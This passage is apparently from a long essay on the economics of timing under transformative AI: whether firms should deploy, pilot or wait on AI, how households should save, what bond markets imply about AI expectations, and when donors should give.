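Tewari's numerical experiments use the values in the table above and a moderate amount of uncertainty about M.

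| μ | ρ | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

Doing nothing is never the best choice in these five cases. It is best only when Tewari assumes slow progress and a system that is hard to upgrade. When μ is 1.4, for instance, doing nothing is best if ρ is below about 0.66, but the firm then has almost no chance of ever finding AI worth deploying, so it is closer to giving up on AI than to waiting for it. When μ is 1.8, a firm that only waits has about a 5% chance of deploying later, compared with 57% for a firm that has run a pilot.

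The waiting paradox is correspondingly weak for firms that do nothing. When μ is 1.8, faster progress favours waiting over deploying only if ρ is below about 0.04, but it favours a pilot over deploying for any ρ up to about 0.69. As the outlook for AI improves, the ρ needed to justify deployment first falls and then rises, from about 0.66 when μ is 1.4 to 0.48 when μ is 1.8 and 0.73 when μ is 2.4.

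Tewari says these numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The example assumes that a firm learns twice as much from a pilot as from full deployment, at 6% of the cost, and the case for piloting depends heavily on how much the firm learns. If it learned only as much as from deployment, the pilot would be worth −0.045 with μ at 1.8, and a firm with a low ρ would do better to wait. With μ at 2.4, the pilot would still beat waiting by a wide margin. So when progress is slower, a firm has to learn more from a pilot to justify running it.

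Tewari's model leaves out some things that favour early deployment. It has no competition between firms, except in an extension that subtracts a fixed penalty for entering the market late. In the model, a firm that has deployed also can't pay for a second, better system if AI turns out to be far ahead of expectations. But the model also favours early deployment by treating an upgradable design as free, although Tewari accepts that it can make a system slower, more complex and more expensive.

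### What firms have done

Some evidence suggests that firms invest less when AI makes their future harder to predict. Tewari reports that Gandhi, Kedia and colleagues, in *Awaiting the Prompt?* (2026), found that firms whose workforces were more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They explain this by the option to wait, with firms putting off spending they could not reverse because they did not know what the new technology would cost them or do for them.

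*Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk* (Gandhi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) supports the uncertainty part of this explanation. It compares US firms' borrowing costs in the two years before and after the launch. The gap between a firm's bond yields and government bond yields widened by nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra workforce exposure. On the $1.74 trillion of bonds that highly exposed firms had issued, this comes to about $1.39 billion a year in extra interest. The same firms' share prices rose, as did the volatility implied by option prices and the disagreement among analysts, so investors apparently expected both larger gains and larger losses.

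The bond results also suggest another reason for lower investment, since firms that pay more to borrow may invest less even if they see no value in waiting. But an increase of 0.08 points is probably too small to explain a large cut. A bigger worry is that interest rates were rising fast when ChatGPT appeared, and firms with many office workers may have responded to the higher rates differently from factories or shops.

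More recent spending data point the other way. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) sorts firms by their AI betas, which measure how sensitive their share prices are to AI, as of September 2025. Over the next three quarters, firms with higher AI betas increased their capital spending faster. There was no clear difference in research and development spending after controlling for other firm characteristics. These findings don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because the two measures may capture different firms. Workforce exposure identifies firms whose staff do work that AI could take over, while a high AI beta may identify firms that sell AI or build data centres for it. Such firms have less reason to delay investment while demand for what they sell is booming.

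*The macroeconomic effects of AI uncertainty* (2026) measures uncertainty about AI from newspaper coverage. Sudden increases in this measure lowered share prices, hours worked and wages across the economy, with smaller and less persistent effects on employment and output. We would expect this pattern if firms were keeping their options open, because an employer can restore lost hours more easily than lost staff. But hours also tend to move before jobs in ordinary downturns, so the pattern is only weak evidence for option value.

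Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Around 70% of firms were actively using AI, but the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Many firms may be closer to Tewari's pilot than to full deployment or waiting, although executives' own use is a poor measure of how deeply a firm has adopted AI.

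Direct evidence on whether adopting late is worthwhile is harder to find. In *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025) followed more than 3,000 listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022. They scored each company's AI capability from its annual reports, AI-related assets and job advertisements. They also scored how ready the company's technical fields were for AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, by counting how often patents combined those fields with AI. AI capability raised productivity more for companies in readier fields, and Zeng and colleagues advise companies in less ready fields to consider "strategic waiting".

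In an appendix, they compare early adopters, which recruited AI staff in 2016 or 2017, with late adopters, which did not. Among late adopters, the effect of AI capability on the next year's revenue per employee improved by an estimated 0.106 from the least ready field to the most ready. Among early adopters, the estimate was 0.013, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zeng and colleagues conclude that companies which adopt AI before their field is ready miss the benefits of readiness.

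This evidence for waiting is weaker than it seems. The estimates are imprecise enough that the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. The "late" group also includes companies that never adopted AI. By the study's figures, late adopters gained from extra AI capability only if their readiness score was above about 0.75, and the average company scored 0.48. At that score, late adopters did no better than early ones. The data end in 2022, so they cover technologies such as image recognition and welding robots but almost none of today's general-purpose models.

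There is stronger evidence that the benefits came from progress in a field as a whole. Companies saw no clear gain from moving into fields better suited to AI. A single company can do little to speed up its whole field, so it makes some sense to wait until the field is ready.

### When waiting closes options

Arrow and Fisher's argument favours whichever choice people can still undo, which is sometimes to act early rather than wait. Suppose a factory is polluting a wetland, and nobody knows how much the wetland is worth. If the government restricts the pollution now and later learns that the wetland matters little, it can lift the restriction. If it waits to learn the wetland's value before acting, the wetland may be dead by then.

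Waiting for AI can be irreversible in the same way. A researcher cannot recover unworked hours, and a laboratory that stops hiring may lose the people who know how its equipment works. Keeping a team together preserves the option but means continuing to pay the team. In the worked example, paying more than 16 for the year would cancel the whole advantage of waiting. Some opportunities also close on a fixed date, and a rival may take others first.

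The worked example also favored waiting by assuming that the owner would learn the project's value just by letting a year pass. Often people can learn this only by trying. Suppose that a year of waiting reveals nothing, but a trial that costs 10 reveals whether the project is worth 180 or 60. The trial is worth 36 − 10 = 26, compared with 20 for going ahead at once and 18 for waiting. Any trial that costs less than 16 is better than both.

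The history of electricity shows why firms may have to learn in this way. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee in June, Rinehart (2026) described how factories were built around large central engines that drove the machinery through belts. Electric power made a different kind of factory possible, but the largest gains came only after manufacturers had learned to reorganise production around it. A manufacturer who waited for better motors would still have had to learn how to reorganise, though perhaps by copying other factories. Rinehart expects productivity gains from generative AI to depend on a similarly slow process.

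Tewari warns that a pilot without a clear end can become a permanent expense, and suggests deciding in advance which result would lead to full deployment and which would end the project. Someone who is waiting should likewise decide in advance what news would change their plans, because waiting has no option value if no likely news would change them.

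## Whether to use money now or keep it: households and present-day charity

A firm that holds back money can decide later what to buy, but only if money is still worth having. After a catastrophe that kills everyone, savings are worth nothing. If AI makes nearly everything cheap and everybody shares in the gains, savings are worth a little. If AI takes over paid work while property keeps its value, a family may have to live on what it already owns, so its savings matter a great deal.

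### What a saved dollar is worth

Suppose a dollar spent today has a value of 1. The table gives one possible set of probabilities and values for a dollar saved instead, not counting investment returns.

| Outcome | Chance | Value of a saved dollar | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| General abundance | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wages collapse, property keeps its value | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
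| Total | 1.0 | | 1.0 |

With these numbers, saving and spending are equally valuable, and nine tenths of the value of saving comes from the outcome in which wages collapse. The balance between abundance and catastrophe hardly affects the total. Moving ten percentage points of probability from abundance to catastrophe lowers it by 0.02, while moving them from abundance to the collapse in wages raises it by 0.28. A household that thinks AI may change little can add a fourth outcome, in which a saved dollar is worth about 1, as in ordinary retirement planning, and the total stays at 1.0.

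The choice of investment can matter as much as the amount saved, because returns also differ between outcomes. Suppose the household buys shares that triple in value if wages collapse and keep their value otherwise. The total rises to 2.8, or somewhat less if each extra dollar matters less to a richer family. If the household instead owns something that loses half its value when wages collapse, such as a flat in a district full of office workers, the total falls to 0.55.

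Households could buy shares in AI companies as insurance against an AI boom that reduces their consumption, but these shares may already be expensive because other investors want the same insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote except for the preface, models such investors. They can't buy privately held AI capital, so they pay a premium for the shares they can buy.

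### Whether capital will matter more after AGI

The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* disputes the claim that money won't matter after AGI. It argues that AI which replaces labour makes other inputs to production, such as factories and data centres, more important relative to people. This lets those who already hold power do more with it and gives society less reason to look after everyone else. A note added later at the top of the essay says that "capital" doesn't just mean money, and that the main concern is humanity's position as a whole, not inequality between people. So the essay is less an argument for personal saving than its title suggests. A family with a modest pension fund could own a little capital and still have no influence over how society treats them.

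In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell discusses the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich tend to grow their wealth faster than the poor, because they save more of their income and can hire better money managers. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. Full automation would favour owners of capital even more, because other people could no longer catch up by working. Small savers would be better off than people with nothing, but they would still fall behind the rich.

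Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that wages shrink to a negligible share of income only under extreme conditions. Either AI makes labour worthless however much capital there is, or capital accumulates forever without its return falling so low that people stop adding to it. He finds the second condition implausible if production needs anything in limited supply, such as land. This is a good objection to a forecast for the 22nd century, but it is less reassuring to a 45-year-old accountant, whose salary could disappear within a few years even if wages across the economy later recover.

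Savings may also fail to survive the transition. A government could take over the economy, a war could destroy property, or new rulers could hand out wealth to their supporters. *Keeping capital is the challenge* accepts that capital will probably matter more, but argues that today's investments will hold their value only if reliable information remains available. An investor who can't tell a real company from an invented one can easily lose everything. Even savings that survive may buy little that their owner still lacks. The main exception would be something people always want more of, such as extra years of life, if money could buy them.

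Redistribution is probably the greatest uncertainty. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that people with little savings might be unable to support themselves after AGI. They compare remedies in which a government pays everyone a basic income, provides free food and housing, gives each citizen shares, or owns a large fund and distributes its dividends. Suppose that in half the cases where wages collapse, one of these schemes reduces the value of a saved dollar from 3 to 0.5. The total in the table then falls from 1.0 to 0.625, and the household should spend more now unless its investments grow by at least 60%.

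Trammell and Ho don't think anyone can count on such support. Democracy and the welfare state developed when workers were valuable and could strike, and governments may become less generous once robots do the work. But rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. Even if generous support comes, it may start years after the first large job losses, so a household that expects it still has reason to save enough for those years.

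### Why expecting riches or death reduces saving

People save when they have plenty so that they can spend more when they have less. Someone who expects to be rich or dead next year has little reason to save this year. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in a January 2023 essay. If many people expect AI to make them rich or kill them, they save less and borrow more, and interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend.

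The standard formula is

r = ρ + σ × g

where r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and g is the expected growth rate. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they die first, and σ measures how strongly they prefer a steady standard of living. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

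Because nobody is certain when AI will arrive, Chow and colleagues also built a model with a range of dates. They used Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The yearly chance of its arrival starts at 2% and rises to 4% after 2036. They assumed a 15% chance that this AI would kill everyone, and growth of 30% a year if it did not. The model's 30-year real interest rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if people expect no such AI. As in the table, whether the AI is wonderful or deadly makes little difference, since raising the chance of extinction from 0 to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Earlier dates matter far more, and a 50% chance of arrival within five years adds 13 percentage points to the rate.

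The actual 30-year rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors saw little chance of transformative AI for decades or the market was wrong.

People seem to save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy, and people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The evidence on expected wealth comes from the essay's academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023). Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries, the paper found that higher growth expectations raise long-term real interest rates. But no country in those data expected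 growth near 30%, so applying the model to such growth is a very long extrapolation.

The essay also advises anyone who thinks the market underestimates AI to save less, or even borrow. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead next year, and otherwise your income stays the same. A $10 loan at zero interest then costs you only $5 on average, and borrowing remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%.

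This example assumes that survivors keep their incomes. Debt looks much worse under the weights in the table. Someone who borrows against a future salary never has to repay after a catastrophe and can repay easily amid abundance, but if wages collapse, repaying each dollar is three times as burdensome as it would be today. The average burden of a borrowed dollar is again 1.0, before interest.

### Saving to own a share of AI

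Chow and colleagues considered the objection that AI might enrich only a small elite, in which case everyone else would go on saving. They replied that interest rates mostly reflect the choices of the wealthy, and that 30% growth would have to benefit the whole economy. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) extends the objection by asking what happens if households compete to be among the winners.

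In his model, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. The total amount of labour doesn't change, but richer households control more of it. Compared with a household of average wealth, a household controls this much AI labour:

(its wealth / average wealth)^λ

If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour. If λ is 2, a household with twice the average wealth gets four times as much as one with average wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount, and the model becomes a version of Chow and colleagues' model without extinction. Maresca runs the model with Cotra's forecasts and with forecasts from the forecasting website Metaculus, which gave early dates a higher probability.

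| Forecast | One-year rate, equal shares | One-year rate, shares by wealth (λ = 1) | 30-year rate, equal shares | 30-year rate, shares by wealth (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

When shares depend on wealth, households begin by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces. When shares are equal, households instead run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later.

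Interest rates rise in this model even though people save more, which would normally push rates down. Owning capital brings a share of future AI labour on top of the usual return, and lending money does not, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders. The ordinary return on capital falls because there is so much more of it.

No household gets ahead in this race, because they all start equally rich and save equally fast. Their shares stay equal, and they have only consumed less. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. A household that refused to take part would fall behind the rest.

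Maresca calls the 80% figure extreme and expects real behaviour to be milder. He also assumes that the total amount of AI labour is fixed, which intensifies competition between households because one's gain is another's loss. If people can build more AI labour by investing in it, a household that starts late can still acquire some. Whatever the exact figure, people who expect wealth to decide who benefits from AI have a reason to save more, even if they also expect the economy to grow very fast.

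### What bond markets have shown since

Chow's and Maresca's models predict opposite changes in saving, but both predict higher interest rates, and rates have risen. The best measure is the yield on TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The 30-year TIPS yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It reached 2.973% at an auction in August 2026, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The 10-year yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

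If AI explained the whole rise of about 1.4 points, Chow and colleagues' model would imply a somewhat over 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. That is far from the forecasts of AI researchers who expect it in 2027.

AI can't explain the whole rise in real yields. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that they jumped after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and again after the start of the US-Iran war. Axios' *What the rise in "real yields" says about markets* (2026) gives three further reasons: lower fears of inflation, growing government deficits and strong demand for capital in an economy driven by AI. Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026) describes governments and companies competing for the same pool of money during the biggest investment boom in decades. Companies that borrow to build data centres can push up interest rates even if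 households don't change how much they save.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to isolate the effect of AI news by examining US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. On the simple theory, impressive new models should raise long-term yields. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier. Dropping any one, two or three releases didn't remove the pattern.

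If the simplest model is taken literally, an average release lowered either investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Both are strange reactions to good news about AI, so Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save most of what they earn. AI may also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, an idea that *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* develops.

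Maresca now has a model in which rates fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract of his later paper, in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11%, while the safe interest rate drops to near zero and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets, and the households whose demand sets the price of safe bonds save more because they expect to consume less.

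Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell after companies released models they kept under their own control, but rose after releases of models that anyone could download. A theory of AI and saving that treats all AI progress alike can't explain both results.

Markets might also ignore short timelines altogether. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a reply to Chow and colleagues (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis), argues that investors can't expect to get rich by betting on AI, because by the time the bet pays off they will be either dead or too rich to care. An investor who expects AI soon will instead spend more, but one person's spending is too small to move the market, so a minority could be right about AI without visibly affecting bond prices. This argument is weaker if the market would come to expect AI a few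 years before it arrives, since the investor would then have time to enjoy the winnings.

Bond yields are therefore a poor guide to when AI will come or whether to save for it, though they do affect what a cautious saver earns. At a real yield of 2.97%, money grows about 2.4-fold in 30 years but only 9% in three. A saver who buys long-term bonds and sells them early also risks a loss. If real rates rose from 3% to 6%, the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years would fall by about 44%.

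### What people do about retirement

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the best-known people to have stopped saving. "I do not save for retirement right now," he said in an interview that TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) reported in October. He has a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, from his time at Google, but he hasn't paid into it for a decade. Soares thinks superintelligent AI is likely to kill everyone, but that people could still stop its development.

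Elon Musk gives the same advice but expects the opposite outcome. He predicts that within a decade or two AI will create so much abundance that people won't need to save for retirement. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, the economist Schrager (2026) replies that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics. She calls herself an AI optimist and has put her own money into an index fund.

In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, posted in November, Annapurna (2026) asked readers of the forum LessWrong, many of whom expect superintelligence soon, whether they had stopped saving, cut their hours or hurried to do things they had always wanted to do. The first two people to reply argued against such changes. One said that anyone who fears a permanent underclass should try to stay out of it, which is no reason to save less. This reader also saw no point in rushing through lifetime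 ambitions unless superintelligence would make some of them impossible. The other had become more careful with money and said that even someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%.

Two replies are little evidence of what most readers do, but the last point is sound, and a simple calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose you have a fixed sum to divide between two periods that matter equally to you, and an extra dollar does half as much good when you are already spending twice as much. If you are sure to live through both periods, you should save half. If you have only a 20% chance of reaching the second, you should still save a sixth. Saving nothing makes sense only for someone who is nearly certain that the money will be useless, or who already has enough.

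For many families, building an emergency fund is more urgent than deciding how much to save for life after AI. According to a Federal Reserve survey that Fortune cites, only 55% of American adults have three months' expenses set aside, and fewer than half could pay a $2,000 bill from savings. An emergency fund helps just as much whether a breadwinner loses a job to AI next year or for some other reason. It is also easier to reach than money in a 401(k), where withdrawals before the age of 59½ usually carry a 10% penalty as well as income tax. A 35-year-old worker who expects the difficult years to come soon therefore has a reason to hold more outside the account, though giving up an employer's matching contributions to do so would be expensive.

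### Charity for people alive now

Donors who want to help people alive today have to ask whether their money, and the help it buys, will still be useful later. Some projects deliver their benefits at once, but others spread them over decades, and AGI may arrive before most of those later benefits do.

Suppose one project delivers 10 units of good immediately, and another delivers 2 units at the end of each year for 20 years. Without AI, the slow project is worth 40 and is clearly better. Now suppose there is an arrival hazard h, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before, and that benefits count only if they come before AGI. A project that delivers b units a year for n years is then worth, on average,

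b × (1 − h) × [1 − (1 − h)^n] / h

With a hazard of 20%, the slow project is worth about 7.9, less than the 10 units delivered at once. Even if each payment came at the start of the year, the project would be worth only 9.9.

| Yearly arrival hazard | Slow project, if benefits after AGI count for nothing | Slow project, if they count half |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 32.6 | 36.3 |
| 5% | 24.4 | 32.2 |
| 10% | 15.8 | 27.9 |
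| 20% | 7.9 | 24.0 |
| 35% | 3.7 | 21.9 |

The fast project is better only if the hazard is above about 16% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a hazard far below that, so a donor who agrees with the panel should still choose the slow project.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that benefits after AGI count for nothing. At a hazard of 20%, the slow project becomes the better choice again if later benefits keep just 7% of their value. Some projects may have no later benefits, such as training that raises a worker's wages only until AI takes the job. But a child whom a charity saves from malaria is still alive after AGI, and may have a longer and better life than anyone could expect today. Charities that prevent deaths therefore lose much less value from short timelines than charities that raise earnings, and may even gain some.

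Short timelines can also change which version of a project is the best value. A cheap mosquito net that lasts one year may be better than an expensive one that lasts many years. A treatment too expensive for a charity to provide for a lifetime may be good value if the patient needs it only until AI finds a cure. If AI takes longer than expected, the charity has to replace the nets or pay for more treatment.

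### The case for giving faster, and the replies

In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025) argues from a small donor's point of view for giving generously to global health now. ScienceMon is a biologist who has pledged through Giving What We Can to give part of their income to effective charities. If superintelligence comes soon and goes badly, ScienceMon won't be around to help anyone in 2040. If it goes well, nobody will need the help much.

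Tristan Cook had developed a similar argument a few years earlier for donors who fund global health and animal welfare. Most of the best projects in these fields are slow, such as improving education or passing animal welfare laws. Cook argues that as AGI becomes more likely, donors should move some money to fast projects, such as pain relief, and spend more quickly overall. He also suggests preparing for a warning. If it became clear that AGI was a year away, donors could put all their remaining money into fast projects, provided that organisations able to use it already existed. This is a reason to hold a reserve, but to spend it before AGI arrives. Cook offered his model as an illustration and cautioned that its results were sensitive to its inputs.

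In reply to ScienceMon, Maresca argued that if AI replaces nearly all human labour, wealth after AGI may depend mainly on wealth before it, and billions of people without savings may need help. A donor who saves now would have more to give them, particularly if returns on capital rise. Animals may need help too, since a future that is good for people could still be bad for them.

Cook replied that capital probably won't be useful after AGI. He thinks the most likely result is that humans lose control or die out, and that most of the good futures will look very strange. For example, if a superintelligence carried out what humanity would want on careful reflection, it isn't clear that rich people's wishes should count for more than anyone else's.

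Maresca's scenario resembles the third row of the household table, but a donor should give it less weight than a family does. A family saves to protect itself, and it may have no one else to rely on. A donor's savings are useful only if the poor still need help later, governments don't provide it, and the donor's property survives. The savings also have to do more good than giving the same money to people who are very poor today. High investment returns could make up for some of this, but a donor who gives to today's poor can be sure the need exists.

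Jackson Wagner had a different objection to Cook's argument. He thought a donor who becomes convinced that AGI is about to transform the world should try to influence that transformation. Putting all their money into quick relief instead seemed to him almost like a parody. When ScienceMon took this as a rebuke, Wagner explained that he had been thinking of donors with billions, and that anyone who gives to effective global health charities is doing something admirable. He also granted that quick relief looks good to someone who is practically certain that AI will kill everyone and that nothing can prevent it.

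Wagner then proposed looking for projects between ordinary charity and AI safety research. Reforming clinical trials could bring AI's medical discoveries to patients sooner, and persuading governments to pay for new treatments could get them to poor countries. Reducing the risk of war would be valuable even if AI progress stalled. He disagreed with Maresca about saving, because Maresca's unequal future is only one of many possibilities and money can do more before the outcome is settled. The projects he proposed are harder to evaluate than a malaria programme, so a small donor may reasonably prefer to support work whose results others have already measured.

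Wagner's objection about what to fund applies to donors who want to do as much good as possible over the long run. It has less force for donors who feel a particular duty to people who are poor or ill today, because they can't meet that duty by waiting or by influencing the distant future.

Suppose a charity can prevent one death for every $5,000, and a donor has $100,000. If the donor gives the money now, it saves 20 people. If the donor waits five years, and the money triples while the charity's costs stay the same, it can save 60. But those will be different people, and the first 20 will have died. AI may also have helped eradicate the disease by then, in which case the donor's $300,000 can't save anyone from it.

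## Whether large donors should hold their money for the transition

A donor with $10 billion can't give it all to the best charity they know of, as a donor with $100,000 can, because the best charities would run out of useful things to do with the money. Donors who want to influence how AI turns out already have this problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, estimates that AI safety charities spend about $1 billion a year, while almost $100 billion is available for such work, mostly from Anthropic. He adds that another person he considers reasonable puts the available amount at about $40 billion. Good opportunities remain, but he thinks they are several times worse than the average grant.

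MacAskill's solution is to invest most of the money and spend it during the intelligence explosion.

### The returns MacAskill expects

MacAskill and Davidson's forecast of 10- to 100-fold investment growth is based on their view, in Forethought's July conversation, that the market doesn't seem to have priced in transformative AI. The yearly growth this requires depends on how long the donor holds the investment.

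| Years held | Yearly growth needed for 10 times | Yearly growth needed for 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 115% | 364% |
| 5 | 58% | 151% |
| 10 | 26% | 58% |

Stein-Perlman also thinks that someone who invests well can expect returns of more than 100% a year, which would multiply their money by ten in a little over three years.

The top of the range is hard to reach with a company that is already large. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, and a hundredfold rise would take it to nearly $97 trillion, not far below what the world now produces in a year. Investing in smaller companies or with borrowed money could reach that multiple more easily, but with a greater risk of losing everything. An average can obscure this risk, since an expected tenfold return could mean a 10% chance of multiplying the money by 100 and a 90% chance of losing it all.

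One reader of Manifund's reply to MacAskill objected that if outsized returns were so easy to find, anyone able to earn them should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. Manifund answered that some investments were obvious to people who expected AGI, such as Anthropic, Nvidia, the memory-chip maker Micron and the AI fund Situational Awareness, and that returns like theirs over the last couple of years would easily beat the S&P 500. The reader owned as many such shares as possible, but replied that owning them was very different from knowing what they would return. The reader seems right, because some of the past gains probably came from other investors adopting the same view of AI, which they can only do once.

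High returns alone also don't justify holding the money until the intelligence explosion. If the returns come only from the market underestimating AI, a donor should sell when other investors realize this, which could be years before the explosion. MacAskill and Davidson argue for holding on because of what the money could buy during the explosion.

### What money could buy during the intelligence explosion

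MacAskill and Davidson don't treat AGI as a deadline for spending, because AI that removed the hiring bottleneck would let charities buy more research without recruiting anyone. They suggest using AI systems as researchers for "differential intellectual development", which means speeding up chosen fields relative to the rest. Their examples include defence against biological threats, information security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). They also include neglected subjects that need no laboratory, such as population ethics (how to weigh the interests of people who may never exist) and social choice theory (how a group can turn its members' preferences into a decision). Companies have little reason to pay for work on either of these.

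Suppose a year of research costs $200,000 today, and AI can later do the same work for $20,000. If the donor's money has also grown tenfold by then, each dollar saved today will buy 100 times as much research as a dollar spent now.

But AI labour may not be so cheap. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI systems' demand for computing power to push up its price, perhaps tenfold or more. He thinks prices will stay high until robots can build most of what goes into computers, and by then the explosion may be far advanced. If the price of AI research also rose tenfold, the dollar in the example would buy only 10 times as much research, and the whole gain would come from the investment return. A donor who owned shares in chip makers would have some protection, since those shares would probably rise too.

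Developers might also refuse to sell access to their best AI. During an intelligence explosion, that AI may be worth more to the company as a researcher than any customer would pay for it. A government might restrict access too. Donors could try to agree on access in advance, but a company might not keep the agreement in an emergency.

The "crazy philanthropic bargains" that Forethought describes would arise because relative prices shift before large institutions adjust. AI should make anything that consists mainly of thinking cheap, while land, energy and factories become relatively expensive. MacAskill and Davidson think the patent system would stop making sense. Patents give inventors years of monopoly to recoup the cost of research, which is hard to justify if AI can make the same invention in an afternoon. They also worry that only a small elite will have access to superintelligent medical,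 financial and strategic advice. Paying for other people's access could be a good use of charitable money.

Spending a fortune this quickly would be difficult. A foundation whose $10 billion had grown to $100 billion would have to spend about $274 million a day to use it up in a year, which would involve more proposals than any donor could read. Forethought's October conversation between MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor argues that wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving, and discusses their possible concerns. A donor who plans to delegate during the explosion needs to choose people beforehand, because good judges of grants will be hard to find once everyone wants them.

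### MacAskill's own doubts

MacAskill worries that his whole argument could fail if learning to give well at scale takes real-world time that no amount of thinking can shorten. AI could read every report on a vaccine programme in a minute, but might still have to wait a year to find out whether people took the vaccine.

Suppose each round of grants takes a year and makes the next round 50% more effective. A foundation that completes three rounds before the explosion will be 3.4 times as effective as one that makes its first grants then. Even if those rounds used up 15% of its money and did no good in themselves, it could still do 2.9 times as much good with the rest as the other foundation could with everything. This supports giving some money now, but not necessarily a large amount, because a foundation can learn a lot from many small grants.

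MacAskill seems to accept much of this. In a passage Carol N quotes from the conversation, he divides a donor's options into ordinary giving, investing to give later, and spending now on whatever will help the donor give more, and more effectively, when the crucial time comes. He thinks the last will often look best. Carol N replies that this is hard to separate from ordinary giving, which also gives new charities time to build internal trust and a public reputation. She doubts that donors can go quickly from small sums to huge ones, though she names MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who has.

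MacAskill and Davidson raise other difficulties. New money may crowd out a donor who waits. Spending too much may attract grifters or distort a field. This is a danger both for anyone trying to give away $100 billion in a year and for a donor who increases spending sharply today. There may also be fewer good things left for charity to do in a richer world.

They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Scale is probably an important reason. Someone with $5,000 to give can put all of it into the best opportunity they can find, so they don't need to wait for AI to create more. A small donor also can't easily commission a team of AI researchers or negotiate with a developer for computing power.

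### When everyone's investments grow

A donor with $10 billion would give $500 million before the end of 2029 under the 5% in MacAskill's draft, or $3–5 billion under Manifund's 30–50%. If the remainder grows tenfold, the donor would have $95 billion left under MacAskill's figure and $50–70 billion under Manifund's. Giving six to ten times as much early therefore reduces the later money by between a quarter and a half.

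Manifund thinks this is worth it because the later money will have so much competition. In Carol N's example, the donor's share of funding falls from a half to about 1% even though the money grows tenfold. Let D be the donor's money ($1 billion), O the amount others will give later at today's share prices ($100 billion a year), and G the growth of everyone's investments. The donor's later share of funding is

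G × D / (G × D + G × O) = D / (D + O)

The growth in AI shares, G, cancels out, so the donor's fraction of the total money is the same whether AI shares double or rise a hundredfold. To keep half the total while other people's money grew tenfold, the donor's money would have to grow a thousandfold.

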